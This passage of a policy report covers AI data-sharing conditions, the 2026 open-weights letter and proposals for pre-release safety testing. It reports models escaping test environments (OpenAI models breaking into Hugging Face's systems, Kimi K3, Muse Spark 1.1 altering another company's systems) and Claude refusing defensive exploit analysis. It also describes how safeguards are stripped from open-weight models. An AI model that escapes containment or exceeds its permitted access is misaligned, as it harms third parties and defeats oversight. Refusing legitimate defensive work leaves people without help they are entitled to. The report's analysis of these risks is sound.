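3. People affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors who answer to the members check how people use the data.
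5. Users who break the rules face penalties that grow with the offence.
6. A quick and cheap forum settles disputes.
7. The state recognises the group's right to govern itself.
8. Small commons join together to run larger ones.

The legal form can vary. In a data trust, a trustee has a duty to act in the interests of the people whose data it holds. Members own a data cooperative, much as customers own a credit union.

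**Reciprocal licences** let people use data if they give something back. Creative Commons published four draft "CC signals" in 2025. According to Creative Commons' *CC signals*, all four require credit. One requires only that, while each of the others adds a contribution to whoever shared the data, a contribution to the wider ecosystem, or a requirement that the AI be open. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that credit would mean at least citing the dataset, and that a chatbot would also have to link to pages it used in an answer. Contributions could be in money or in kind.

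Some lawyers think the standard licences are unfair. Okorie and Omino (2025) argue in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that these licences ignore the position of African users in the global data economy. They propose the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which has tiered terms.

**Machine-readable preference signals** are simpler. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers that should stay away. The owner has to know each crawler's name, so the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a vocabulary that describes uses instead. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), lists only two uses, search and training generative AI. An owner can allow or disallow each use, or leave the preference unstated.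 If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies, though a separate contract can override both. An owner cannot use this vocabulary to admit universities and exclude arms makers. The draft still lacks consensus, even though the working group had removed many contentious terms by March 2026.

**Purpose limitation** restricts how data may be used according to why it was collected. European law already applies this principle to personal data, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would extend it to anonymised datasets and to models. Before training, a developer would have to trace where a dataset came from and prove what its collectors had intended, and could then train only a model that served that purpose. The limit would also apply to the trained model. In their example, a hospital that trained a model on recordings could not sell it to an insurer, and an insurer that obtained the recordings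 could not train its own. If a model had dangerous secondary uses, its developer would register it with a public authority.

### The same request from three applicants

Suppose speakers of a small language have recorded thousands of hours of speech so that clinics can offer voice services to patients who cannot read. An ordinary open licence would also let a university use the recordings to train a medical transcription model, let a large AI company add them to the training data for a closed, general-purpose assistant, and let a military contractor use them to train a system that transcribes intercepted phone calls.

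| Condition on the recordings | University | Large AI company | Military contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data commons run by the speakers | Probably yes, under the members' rules | Only on terms the members accept, such as payment | No, if the members exclude military use |
| Credit and a contribution to the ecosystem | Yes, if it gives both | Yes, if it gives both | Yes, if it gives both |
| Credit and open AI only | Yes, if its model is open source | No | No, unless its model is open source |
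| Signal disallowing AI training | Asked not to train | Asked not to train, unless it has a contract | Asked not to train, unless it has a contract |
| Purpose limitation | Yes | No, because the assistant goes far beyond health care | No |

Only the commons and purpose limitation reliably separate the contractor from the university. A contribution is easy for a rich company to make, and a training signal applies equally to small university projects and commercial ones. The "open AI only" condition can also be bypassed, because if the university complies by releasing an open-source model, the Open Source Initiative's definition requires it to let anyone use that model for any purpose, including transcribing intercepted calls.

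Purpose limitation also has odd results because it restricts what data is used for, regardless of who uses it. The contractor could have the recordings for an army clinic, while a linguist at the university who wanted to study dialects might be refused. According to *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*, published by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, some consultation respondents raised the more basic objection that nobody can define an explicit and specific purpose when processing data to train a general model. Financial firms worried that limits set during development would rule out beneficial uses later.

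### Can anyone enforce the conditions?

Many advocates of open data accept the complaints but doubt these remedies. Their first objection is that only honest users will obey. People Creative Commons consulted about its own signals raised a version of this objection, saying that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power" (*Update on CC Signals*, 2026). In December 2025, Creative Commons had announced a plan to test ways of making the signals legally enforceable. It also worked with the group behind RSL, a standard for machine-readable licensing terms, to include a "good faith" contribution in money or in kind.

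The legal force of a preference signal varies by jurisdiction. *Putting GenAI on Notice*, a 2025 legal paper, concludes that following robots.txt is voluntary and that ignoring it is not clearly illegal. In the EU, by contrast, developers may mine content they can lawfully access only if the rights holder has not opted out in a machine-readable way, and providers of general-purpose models must respect such opt-outs.

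Evidence on whether AI bots obey robots.txt is mixed, partly because the bots do different jobs. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tested crawlers and found that those of most large AI companies, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, obeyed the file. ByteDance's crawler read it and ignored it. Of 23 third-party crawlers, 20 never fetched it.

TollBit, which sells websites tools for charging AI bots and so benefits when the problem looks serious, has published more recent figures. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reported that TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter was 30%. But many AI bots fetch a page to answer a user's question and do not collect training data. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to those visits, according to Relevant Audience's *TollBit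 finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*. The 30% figure therefore doesn't measure how often companies train on pages whose owners objected.

A website's content may reach a chatbot even if the AI company's own crawler obeys the site's restrictions. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler a different set of invented facts. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites and used the answers to identify which crawler had supplied each chatbot. Several chatbots repeated facts that only a search engine's crawler had been given. Once a site was in a search index, blocking crawlers or taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of answers.

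All these tests rely on something an outsider can observe, such as a visit or an answer. Reciprocity and purpose limitation are harder to check because they govern what a company does with data in private. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier concede in the abstract of their published paper that purpose limitation is "often impossible to enforce" today, so they want developers to carry the burden of proof. India's audits would help with companies that want Indian contracts, but much less with a foreign military contractor that has already copied the files. A commons that keeps its data behind a login can do better because it can refuse access before anything is copied.

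Control over a dataset can also fail when someone infers its contents from other data. GovLab's participants discussed a navigation app in Taiwan that accurately counted down red lights, although the government kept the signal timings on protected networks. The company had worked out the timings from where and when vehicles stopped.

### What has closed, and to whom

The other objections are that conditions make datasets harder to combine and shut out small users. A team that combines ten datasets has to satisfy ten sets of terms or leave some of the data out, as Kandpal and colleagues left non-commercial work out of the Common Pile. Creative Commons warned after the Delhi summit that overly restrictive rules could enclose the commons, though it thinks having no rules would destroy the trust that sharing depends on.

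The web offers a partial test, because many site owners have begun to refuse AI crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text restricted by robots.txt in the training collections one group audited rose from almost nothing to more than 5%, and to more than a quarter for text from the best-maintained sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked GPTBot by September 2025, as did 25.2% of the top thousand.

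Ordinary websites opt out of AI training far less often. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in October 2026. The share opting out ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. These are probably underestimates, because Lawenda took the sites from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.3% of working sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list.

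Many of the owners may not have chosen to opt out. A single template produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs, and Lawenda traces it to the shop-building platform Shoptet. Shoptet disallows training by default, and the opt-out line appeared on its customers' sites in August or September 2026. Across the companies Lawenda studied, 60% to 95% of sites had an opt-out when it was on by default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. The number of sites that have or have not opted out is therefore poor evidence of what contributors want.

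The sites that block AI crawlers are also unusually valuable. Lawenda cites a comparison in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who obeys these restrictions therefore loses a larger share of reputable news sites than of misinformation sites.

Some evidence suggests that small users bear much of the burden of these restrictions. Among sites that blocked AI crawlers by name, from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland also blocked Common Crawl, the free archive on which many open projects depend. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some websites, particularly news outlets, blocked the popular AI crawlers except for one whose owner had signed a licensing deal. A large company can regain access by paying for a licence, but a university that relies on the free archive usually cannot.

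## The case for releasing model weights openly

A university that cannot afford licensed text, or the processors to train on it, can still use a good model if somebody else trains one and releases the weights. In the summer of 2026 many American companies feared that their government would make such models harder to get. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a free model that rivals the best American ones, and the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. On 22 July more than 200 start-ups wrote to officials to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a broader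 defence of open weights.

### The July 2026 letter

The signatories first argue that open weights would let start-ups, hospitals, farms and schools build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying top prices for every task. Open weights would also increase competition, because many companies could sell services based on the same model. This would push down prices for models, cloud computing and applications. Customers would have more control, because they could keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one provider.

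The rest of the case concerns safety. Closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If society relies on only a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for faults and develop safeguards, and people defending against cyberattacks can use models as capable as the attackers'. (Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that attackers are at least as likely to gain more.)

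The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Licences do little to change this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Meta's models, which the Chinese military allegedly used despite the licence prohibiting it. The signatories still oppose a ban, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need to keep up.

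The signatories ask the US government to widen access to computing power, avoid "premature restrictions" and invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. The request for datasets overlaps with the open data agenda, but the signatories do not promise to publish their own data. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a real problem. They do not explain how to tell the two apart, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to sign later. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to develop competing models from its outputs, as Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note in *If open source is to win, it must go public*.

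### Who signed and what they stand to gain

Microsoft organised the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The day it appeared, Constantin pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, led in closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 names, including Amazon, SpaceX and EleutherAI, but not Anthropic or Ai2.

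| Signatory | Joined | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At the start | More models mean more demand for its chips, and some of its biggest customers are designing their own |
| Microsoft | At the start | Alternatives to OpenAI, in which it is the largest investor, make it less dependent on one supplier |
| Mistral | At the start | It attracted European money as an alternative to foreign closed models |
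| Replit | At the start | It builds services on other companies' models and wants them cheap and easy to customise |
| OpenAI | Later | It mostly sells closed models, but may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer |

Anthropic has the opposite interest. Axios notes that cheap open models could reduce profits at both Anthropic and OpenAI as they prepare to sell shares to the public. By that logic, OpenAI acted against its own interest when it signed the letter, although signing required little of it. Almost everyone in the dispute has money at stake, so their positions are poor evidence of who is right.

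The companies' interests help predict how long they will keep releasing weights. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness to developers covered less than half of the costs at the time. Longer-term strategy must therefore explain most releases, and that strategy can change. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then in April 2026 offered a new model, Muse Spark, only through its own apps and an online service. Users can keep the old Llama weights, but Meta doesn't have to release the weights of its next model.

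### Access, competition and lock-in

In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Michael Frank of the Wilson Center focuses on cost. Frank describes a start-up founder who cut a personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing, and a company, Lindy, that moved its AI assistant from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that running a model on a local device avoids the delay of sending data to a distant server. That delay is a few tens of milliseconds, which makes no difference to a chatbot but could matter to a rescue drone.

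MIT Sloan reports an estimate that customers would save about $25 billion a year by moving from closed models to open ones that were better and cheaper. Nagle, an economist who worked on the estimate, cautions that it leaves out the cost of switching, which can be high for a company that has built its products around a closed model. Some customers also have valid worries about reliability, regulation or security that a closed provider can settle more easily.

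Low prices alone do not seem to attract many customers. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Closed models tended to be expensive and heavily used, while open ones handled large volumes of cheaper work. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The study compares models that differ in quality as well as price, so it cannot show what would happen if one developer cut its prices. Still, the pattern fits the signatories' advice to save the most capable models for hard problems better than it fits their hope that open weights will keep prices down across the market.

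Customers may also become locked in to an open model. A company that adapts one learns its strengths and failures, and much of that knowledge is useless with another model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a developer, a customer that adapts its AI model, and a rival that arrives later. If the customer learns a lot from using the first AI model, the developer has a reason to charge little at the start, since the customer will probably stay and pay later. The developer also withholds some technical information that would make switching easier. If a government then requires full openness, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer raises its initial price and the customer may do less with the AI model than before. This "openness trap" disappears in some cases if the customer's experience carries over to the rival.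 The result is theoretical and assumes that the developer charges a licence fee, so it has little bearing on weights given away free, but it does show that greater openness need not mean lower prices.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Brookings warns that a few closed providers could gain enough power to shape regulation in their favour and keep out new competitors. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, argues that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information, and that officials should not favour one type of model over another.

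According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Mistral has European backing because governments there worry that a foreign company could withdraw a closed model at its own discretion. A government can also force a withdrawal. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security, temporarily pushed Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market. If the weights had been openly released, customers who had downloaded them could have kept running the models.

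Safeguards can also cut customers off. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face's staff first tried to use Claude models to analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an exploit like launching one. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a version compressed by Nvidia. (Cato cites the same incident but wrongly names Claude as the attacker.) The incident is a good example of the value of control over a model, and a ban on Chinese models might have ruled out GLM-5.2. It is weaker evidence against closed models in general, since a provider could offer vetted defenders a version that refuses less.

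Use of open models is also concentrated. Alibaba's Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than double the combined total for the next eight major developers, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Users depend less on Alibaba than they would on a closed provider, because Alibaba cannot take back the copies they have downloaded. But they still rely on it for new versions, much as Llama's users relied on Meta.

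### Whose models other countries use

The letter's title refers to American leadership, and part of the case is strategic. Brookings argues that people abroad will use the best models they can get, so if American developers keep theirs closed, other countries will build on Chinese ones. It compares a ban on Chinese models to the steep US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices in the US while Chinese manufacturers came to dominate markets elsewhere.

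Chinese models do lead, though the size of the lead depends on who is counting:

- Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading language models. Chinese ones overtook American ones in late July 2025 and had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, against 723 million. They also accounted for 70% of new adaptations in February 2026.
- Hugging Face (2026) counted models of every kind, including those from individuals, and put the Chinese share of a year's downloads at 41%.
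- Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted at most one download per user per day. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%.
- Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen alone in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026.

Automated systems often download the same small model repeatedly, so none of these figures measures how many people use a model. Some of the people who compiled the figures also have a stake, because Lambert and Brand's firm, Interconnects AI, signed the letter, as did Hugging Face, where several of Longpre's co-authors work. But all four counts show the same leader.

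American developers can still win users when they release good models. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads expected of a successful model of that size. This supports the claim that American releases would change which models people build on.

It is less clear how much power a country gains when foreigners use its open models. The signatories say that open weights free customers from their supplier. If so, a Brazilian bank that runs Qwen on its own servers depends little on Alibaba, and would depend far more on an American company if it rented that company's closed model. China could still gain some influence, because the bank's staff would know Qwen best and probably want the next version. The model might also contain biases or hidden flaws that the bank could not trace without the training data. The strategic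 argument relies on these weaker kinds of dependence, so Americans have less reason to fear Chinese open models if the signatories are right that open weights give customers control.

### Which arguments need open data

Most of the case needs only the weights.

| Argument | Are open weights enough? | What open training data would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper access | Yes | Little for most users |
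| Competition | Yes, among services built on a model | More groups able to train rival models |
| Customer control | Yes, for running and adapting the model | The option of removing material and retraining |
| Protection from withdrawal | Yes, for versions already released | A better chance of building a successor independently |
| Outside scrutiny | Only in part | A way to trace causes and check the developer's account of training |

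Frank sees no problem with this division, arguing that most users don't need to reproduce a model to benefit from it and that the training data is just "the entire scrapable internet" plus other models' outputs. The first point is right, but the second is wrong because developers select and blend what they scrape, and Kandpal and colleagues found that the choice of dataset alone can change a model's scores.

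The missing data matters most for scrutiny. Weights let testers see much more than a chat window does, which shows only the text produced by a hidden process that may involve several models. With the weights and the code to run them, testers can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains. They can also compare a model's behaviour with the developer's claims, a benefit that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) emphasises. But Tan and colleagues argue that without the data and training methods, outsiders cannot verify safety claims or fully understand why a model behaves as it does.

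Several signatories that release weights keep their training data private. Mistral tells customers that it does not disclose its datasets, partly to protect its intellectual property. The American start-up Reflection released its Beam model in October 2026 without the complete pre-training data, according to Turing Post. Meta published neither the data nor the training code for Llama, and the research institute Stanford HAI calls the company "quite opaque". Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it used no open-source datasets to pre-train its MAI-Thinking-1 model, although the company organised a request for shared datasets. Exceptions include EleutherAI, which publishes its data in full, and Nvidia, which has released large datasets that other developers use.

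The wider trend is towards less disclosure. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data made up 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies, at least eight of which later signed the letter, on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Developers that release weights scored above average. Even so, a company's support for open weights is not evidence that it supports open data. It may support open weights because it expects to compete using data nobody else has.

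### The analogy with open-source software

The signatories compare their cause to the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose programmers let anyone study and change their code. Such software now supports most of the internet, and the US armed forces use it. The parallel is close in some ways, since anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and build a business on it, and thousands of developers have. Brookings points to Linux and Android as evidence that companies can profit from systems they give away.

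Both kinds of openness also allow many people to look for faults. Linus's law, a saying among programmers, is that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but this holds only if people look. At a meeting of government software-security specialists described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), one participant said that nobody really reviews open-source code. That is one person's opinion, but it is a fair reason not to assume that a model is safe because millions have downloaded it.

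Models are also harder to inspect than ordinary software. A programmer can find a fault by reading source code, but weights can't be read that way, so people mostly learn about a model by testing it. Tan and colleagues call weights the finished artefact, whereas source code is the blueprint. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise compares open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, which people can install without seeing the source, and reserves the comparison with open-source software for fully open models. The desktop software comparison slightly undersells open weights, because fine-tuning a model is much easier than altering a program without its source.

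Repairs to a model are also harder to check than repairs to open-source software. Programmers can read a change to a program's code and add it to the shared version, but when somebody fine-tunes a fault out of a model, others have to test the new weights to find out whether the fault has gone and whether anything else has changed. Improvements are harder to pool as well. Tan and colleagues point out that the records of how people use open models, which developers could learn from, are scattered among the many companies that run them.

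The analogy with open-source software is weakest on security updates. Neither a software project nor a model developer can force people to update the copies they already have. But most software patches protect the people who install them, so they want them, while many of a model's safeguards protect other people from its user. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has a reason to keep the old version or strip the safeguards from the new one. The developer cannot watch for such misuse, which is why *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) concludes that rules requiring developers to monitor their models after release do little once the weights are public.

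## The case for safety testing before weights are released

If a developer cannot supervise a model once its weights are public, anyone who wants to check the model has to do so beforehand. Some people therefore want governments to require safety tests before developers release their most capable models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI capabilities could help a small group kill many people or do comparable damage.
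2. People who download a model can remove its safeguards.
3. The developer cannot see what they do with it.
4. Nobody can recall the weights.
5. A developer should therefore publish the weights of a sufficiently capable model only after tests show that the danger is acceptably low.

The argument's premises are factual claims that evidence could support or overturn. Its conclusion also depends on a judgement about how much risk to accept for the benefits of open weights, and on the assumption that tests can find a dangerous capability in time.

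### How well the evidence supports the premises

The claim about mass harm is the least certain. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker than finding that the models did help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened and that people with the motive for one rarely have the expertise, though the fear is that AI will supply it.

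The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including to design explosive devices. Most of the tools named, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on closed models, so keeping weights private does not stop terrorists from using a model.

Any danger that appears in closed models may soon appear in open ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

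The evidence that people can remove safeguards is much stronger. Bengio and colleagues say this is far easier with open-weight models than with closed ones. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites a study in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change. A researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked an open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. That shows the refusals were gone, but not whether the answer would have worked.

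Developers of closed models can at least monitor for misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer could not have done the same for a model running on someone else's hardware. But Anthropic could ban the accounts only after noticing them, so monitoring reduces misuse but doesn't prevent all of it.

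### Why it matters that release is irreversible

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that a government should be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model that threatens public safety, much as aviation regulators can ground a plane. The release of open weights can't be reversed, so a government can only block it beforehand.

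Wrongly holding back a safe model after testing is easier to correct than wrongly approving a dangerous one. The developer can release the safe model later, and users lose some months of benefit. Copies of the dangerous model remain in circulation, and they may become more dangerous as people find better ways to fine-tune them or connect them to other tools.

A model's faults can come to light after its release. During a cybersecurity test, an outside contractor's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, nearly four weeks after putting the model on sale. Meta could still restrict or change that model, but it would lose that control over the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, once it released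 the weights as planned.

Nobody can recall model weights after release, which is a reason to be more certain before releasing a model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Irreversibility alone does not justify withholding a model. Nobody can recall a published textbook either, and hospitals and start-ups lose out while they wait for a better model. The argument is also weaker if people can already download something equally dangerous, so the added risk of each release matters.

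### Amodei's two worries

Amodei applied this argument to the dispute over Chinese models in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that critics of Anthropic's refusal to sign the July letter, including the White House adviser David Sacks, had accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

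Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Whether the public can download the model doesn't affect this risk. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

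He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights from any country can add to these dangers.

The ban under discussion would have stopped American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei argues that it would not stop the Chinese state from building models for its army or terrorists from downloading the open-weight ones, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

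This argument is convincing about states and terrorists but less so about alignment, because a badly aligned model can do damage even when a law-abiding company runs it. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, notes that Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. A ban would reduce the risk of such accidents in American companies, but testing could too, and it would let companies use the models that passed.

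### What he proposes instead

Amodei's first two proposals mainly address Chinese state power. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He argues that China makes too few chips of its own to surpass American models without these imports. He also wants the government to deter industrial-scale distillation, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. He concedes that it is hard to stop, because companies often can't identify the accounts responsible until much of the copying has happened, as TNW (2026) reported.

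Amodei's third proposal addresses misuse and alignment by requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He says the tests should determine whether open models are in fact more dangerous. He also thinks new training methods may make open models safer, and cites joint research by Anthropic and AE Studio. Somebody who rejects his views on China could still accept this proposal.

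### Do attackers have the advantage in biology?

Amodei doubts the July letter's claim that open weights help defenders, mainly because of biological weapons. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. A defence would take years at best, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines.

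Defenders can often move faster in cybersecurity than in biosecurity. If AI helps a company find a flaw in its software, the company can write a fix and send it to millions of computers. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people, and AI can speed up only part of that work.

There is little direct evidence for Amodei's claim. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. They also list defences that can be used before a new vaccine is ready, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling medical equipment. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the US National Academies and the research institute RAND both concluded that an attacker using the AI systems of the time would still need substantial biological expertise. Their reports predate the models of 2026.

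Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions, but it could settle only part of this one. Testers can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country could make and distribute a vaccine. They also have to deal with dual-use biological knowledge. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information needed to create a bioweapon is also needed to create an antidote or a vaccine. A developer that removes too much of it could make the model less useful for medicine.

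### Supporters with no model to sell

Anthropic sells closed models, so it matters that groups without a competing product, such as the Centre for Future Generations, have reached similar conclusions. The Centre proposes tiered access, under which many existing models could remain open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank vets the people who use its medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a secure environment without obtaining the weights. The Centre accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly at all.

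The Centre also objects to letting each company decide whether to release its model's weights. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, yet anyone could download its weights. The Centre acknowledges that those benchmarks differ from Anthropic's undisclosed safety tests, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But as long as each developer sets its own standard, the least cautious one can release a model that the others would have withheld.

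Bengio and colleagues say that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, but they make no specific policy recommendations. They add that open models need extra tests because bad actors can fine-tune them and remove their safeguards. This supports testing, though not necessarily a government's power to block a release.

### Where to draw the line

Proposals for safety testing cover only some models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the US government, to decide which models count as "frontier". It would use benchmark scores, regardless of a model's country of origin or whether it is open or closed. Anthropic's June 2026 framework instead selects models by the computing power used to train them and the size of their developer.

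| Proposal | What triggers testing | Who falls below the threshold | If a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Training with more than $10^{25}$ operations, by a developer that earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Most universities, non-profits and start-ups | Options include fines, a bar on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
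| Hassabis | High enough benchmark scores | Anyone whose models score lower | Reviews are voluntary at first; later, a model that fails could not enter the US market |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Crossing a threshold for a specific threat | Probably many existing models | Access for vetted researchers only, or no release |

Olmo 3 and the first Apertus both fall below the threshold in Anthropic's test if training operations are estimated as $6 \times N \times D$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The main stage of training for the larger Olmo 3 model took about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly a tenth of the threshold. Apertus, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$. A model of that size would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, so a public project could soon do so, but it would still be exempt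 if its revenue and research spending were low enough. Anthropic's rules would therefore affect few of the people who want to publish training data along with their models.

Amodei wants tests for all sufficiently capable models, yet Anthropic's framework would exempt a highly capable model from a developer with modest revenue and spending. Distillation makes such a model more likely, because it lets a developer build a better model with less computing power. Anthropic accepts that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

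Hassabis' benchmarks would catch a capable model no matter how little it cost. However, general benchmarks may miss a specialised model that is weak at most tasks but very good at virology, so the standards body would need separate tests for dangerous skills.

A law also has to make clear that publishing weights counts as release. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill drafted in July, defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer could send the model to outside testers before deploying it.

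### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks and other critics say these rules would benefit closed-model companies. They call this regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest companies shape regulation to keep out competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers.

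OpenAI's own plan for regulation gives the critics some support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan explains in far more detail how federal rules would override state laws than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would carry out the assessments.

Supporters can reply that the thresholds exempt small developers. TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that Anthropic's proposed thresholds would cover only a small number of companies. Anthropic would also have to test its own models. The proposal also limits the regulator in several ways, such as requiring it to go to court before imposing a penalty and to treat equally capable models alike.

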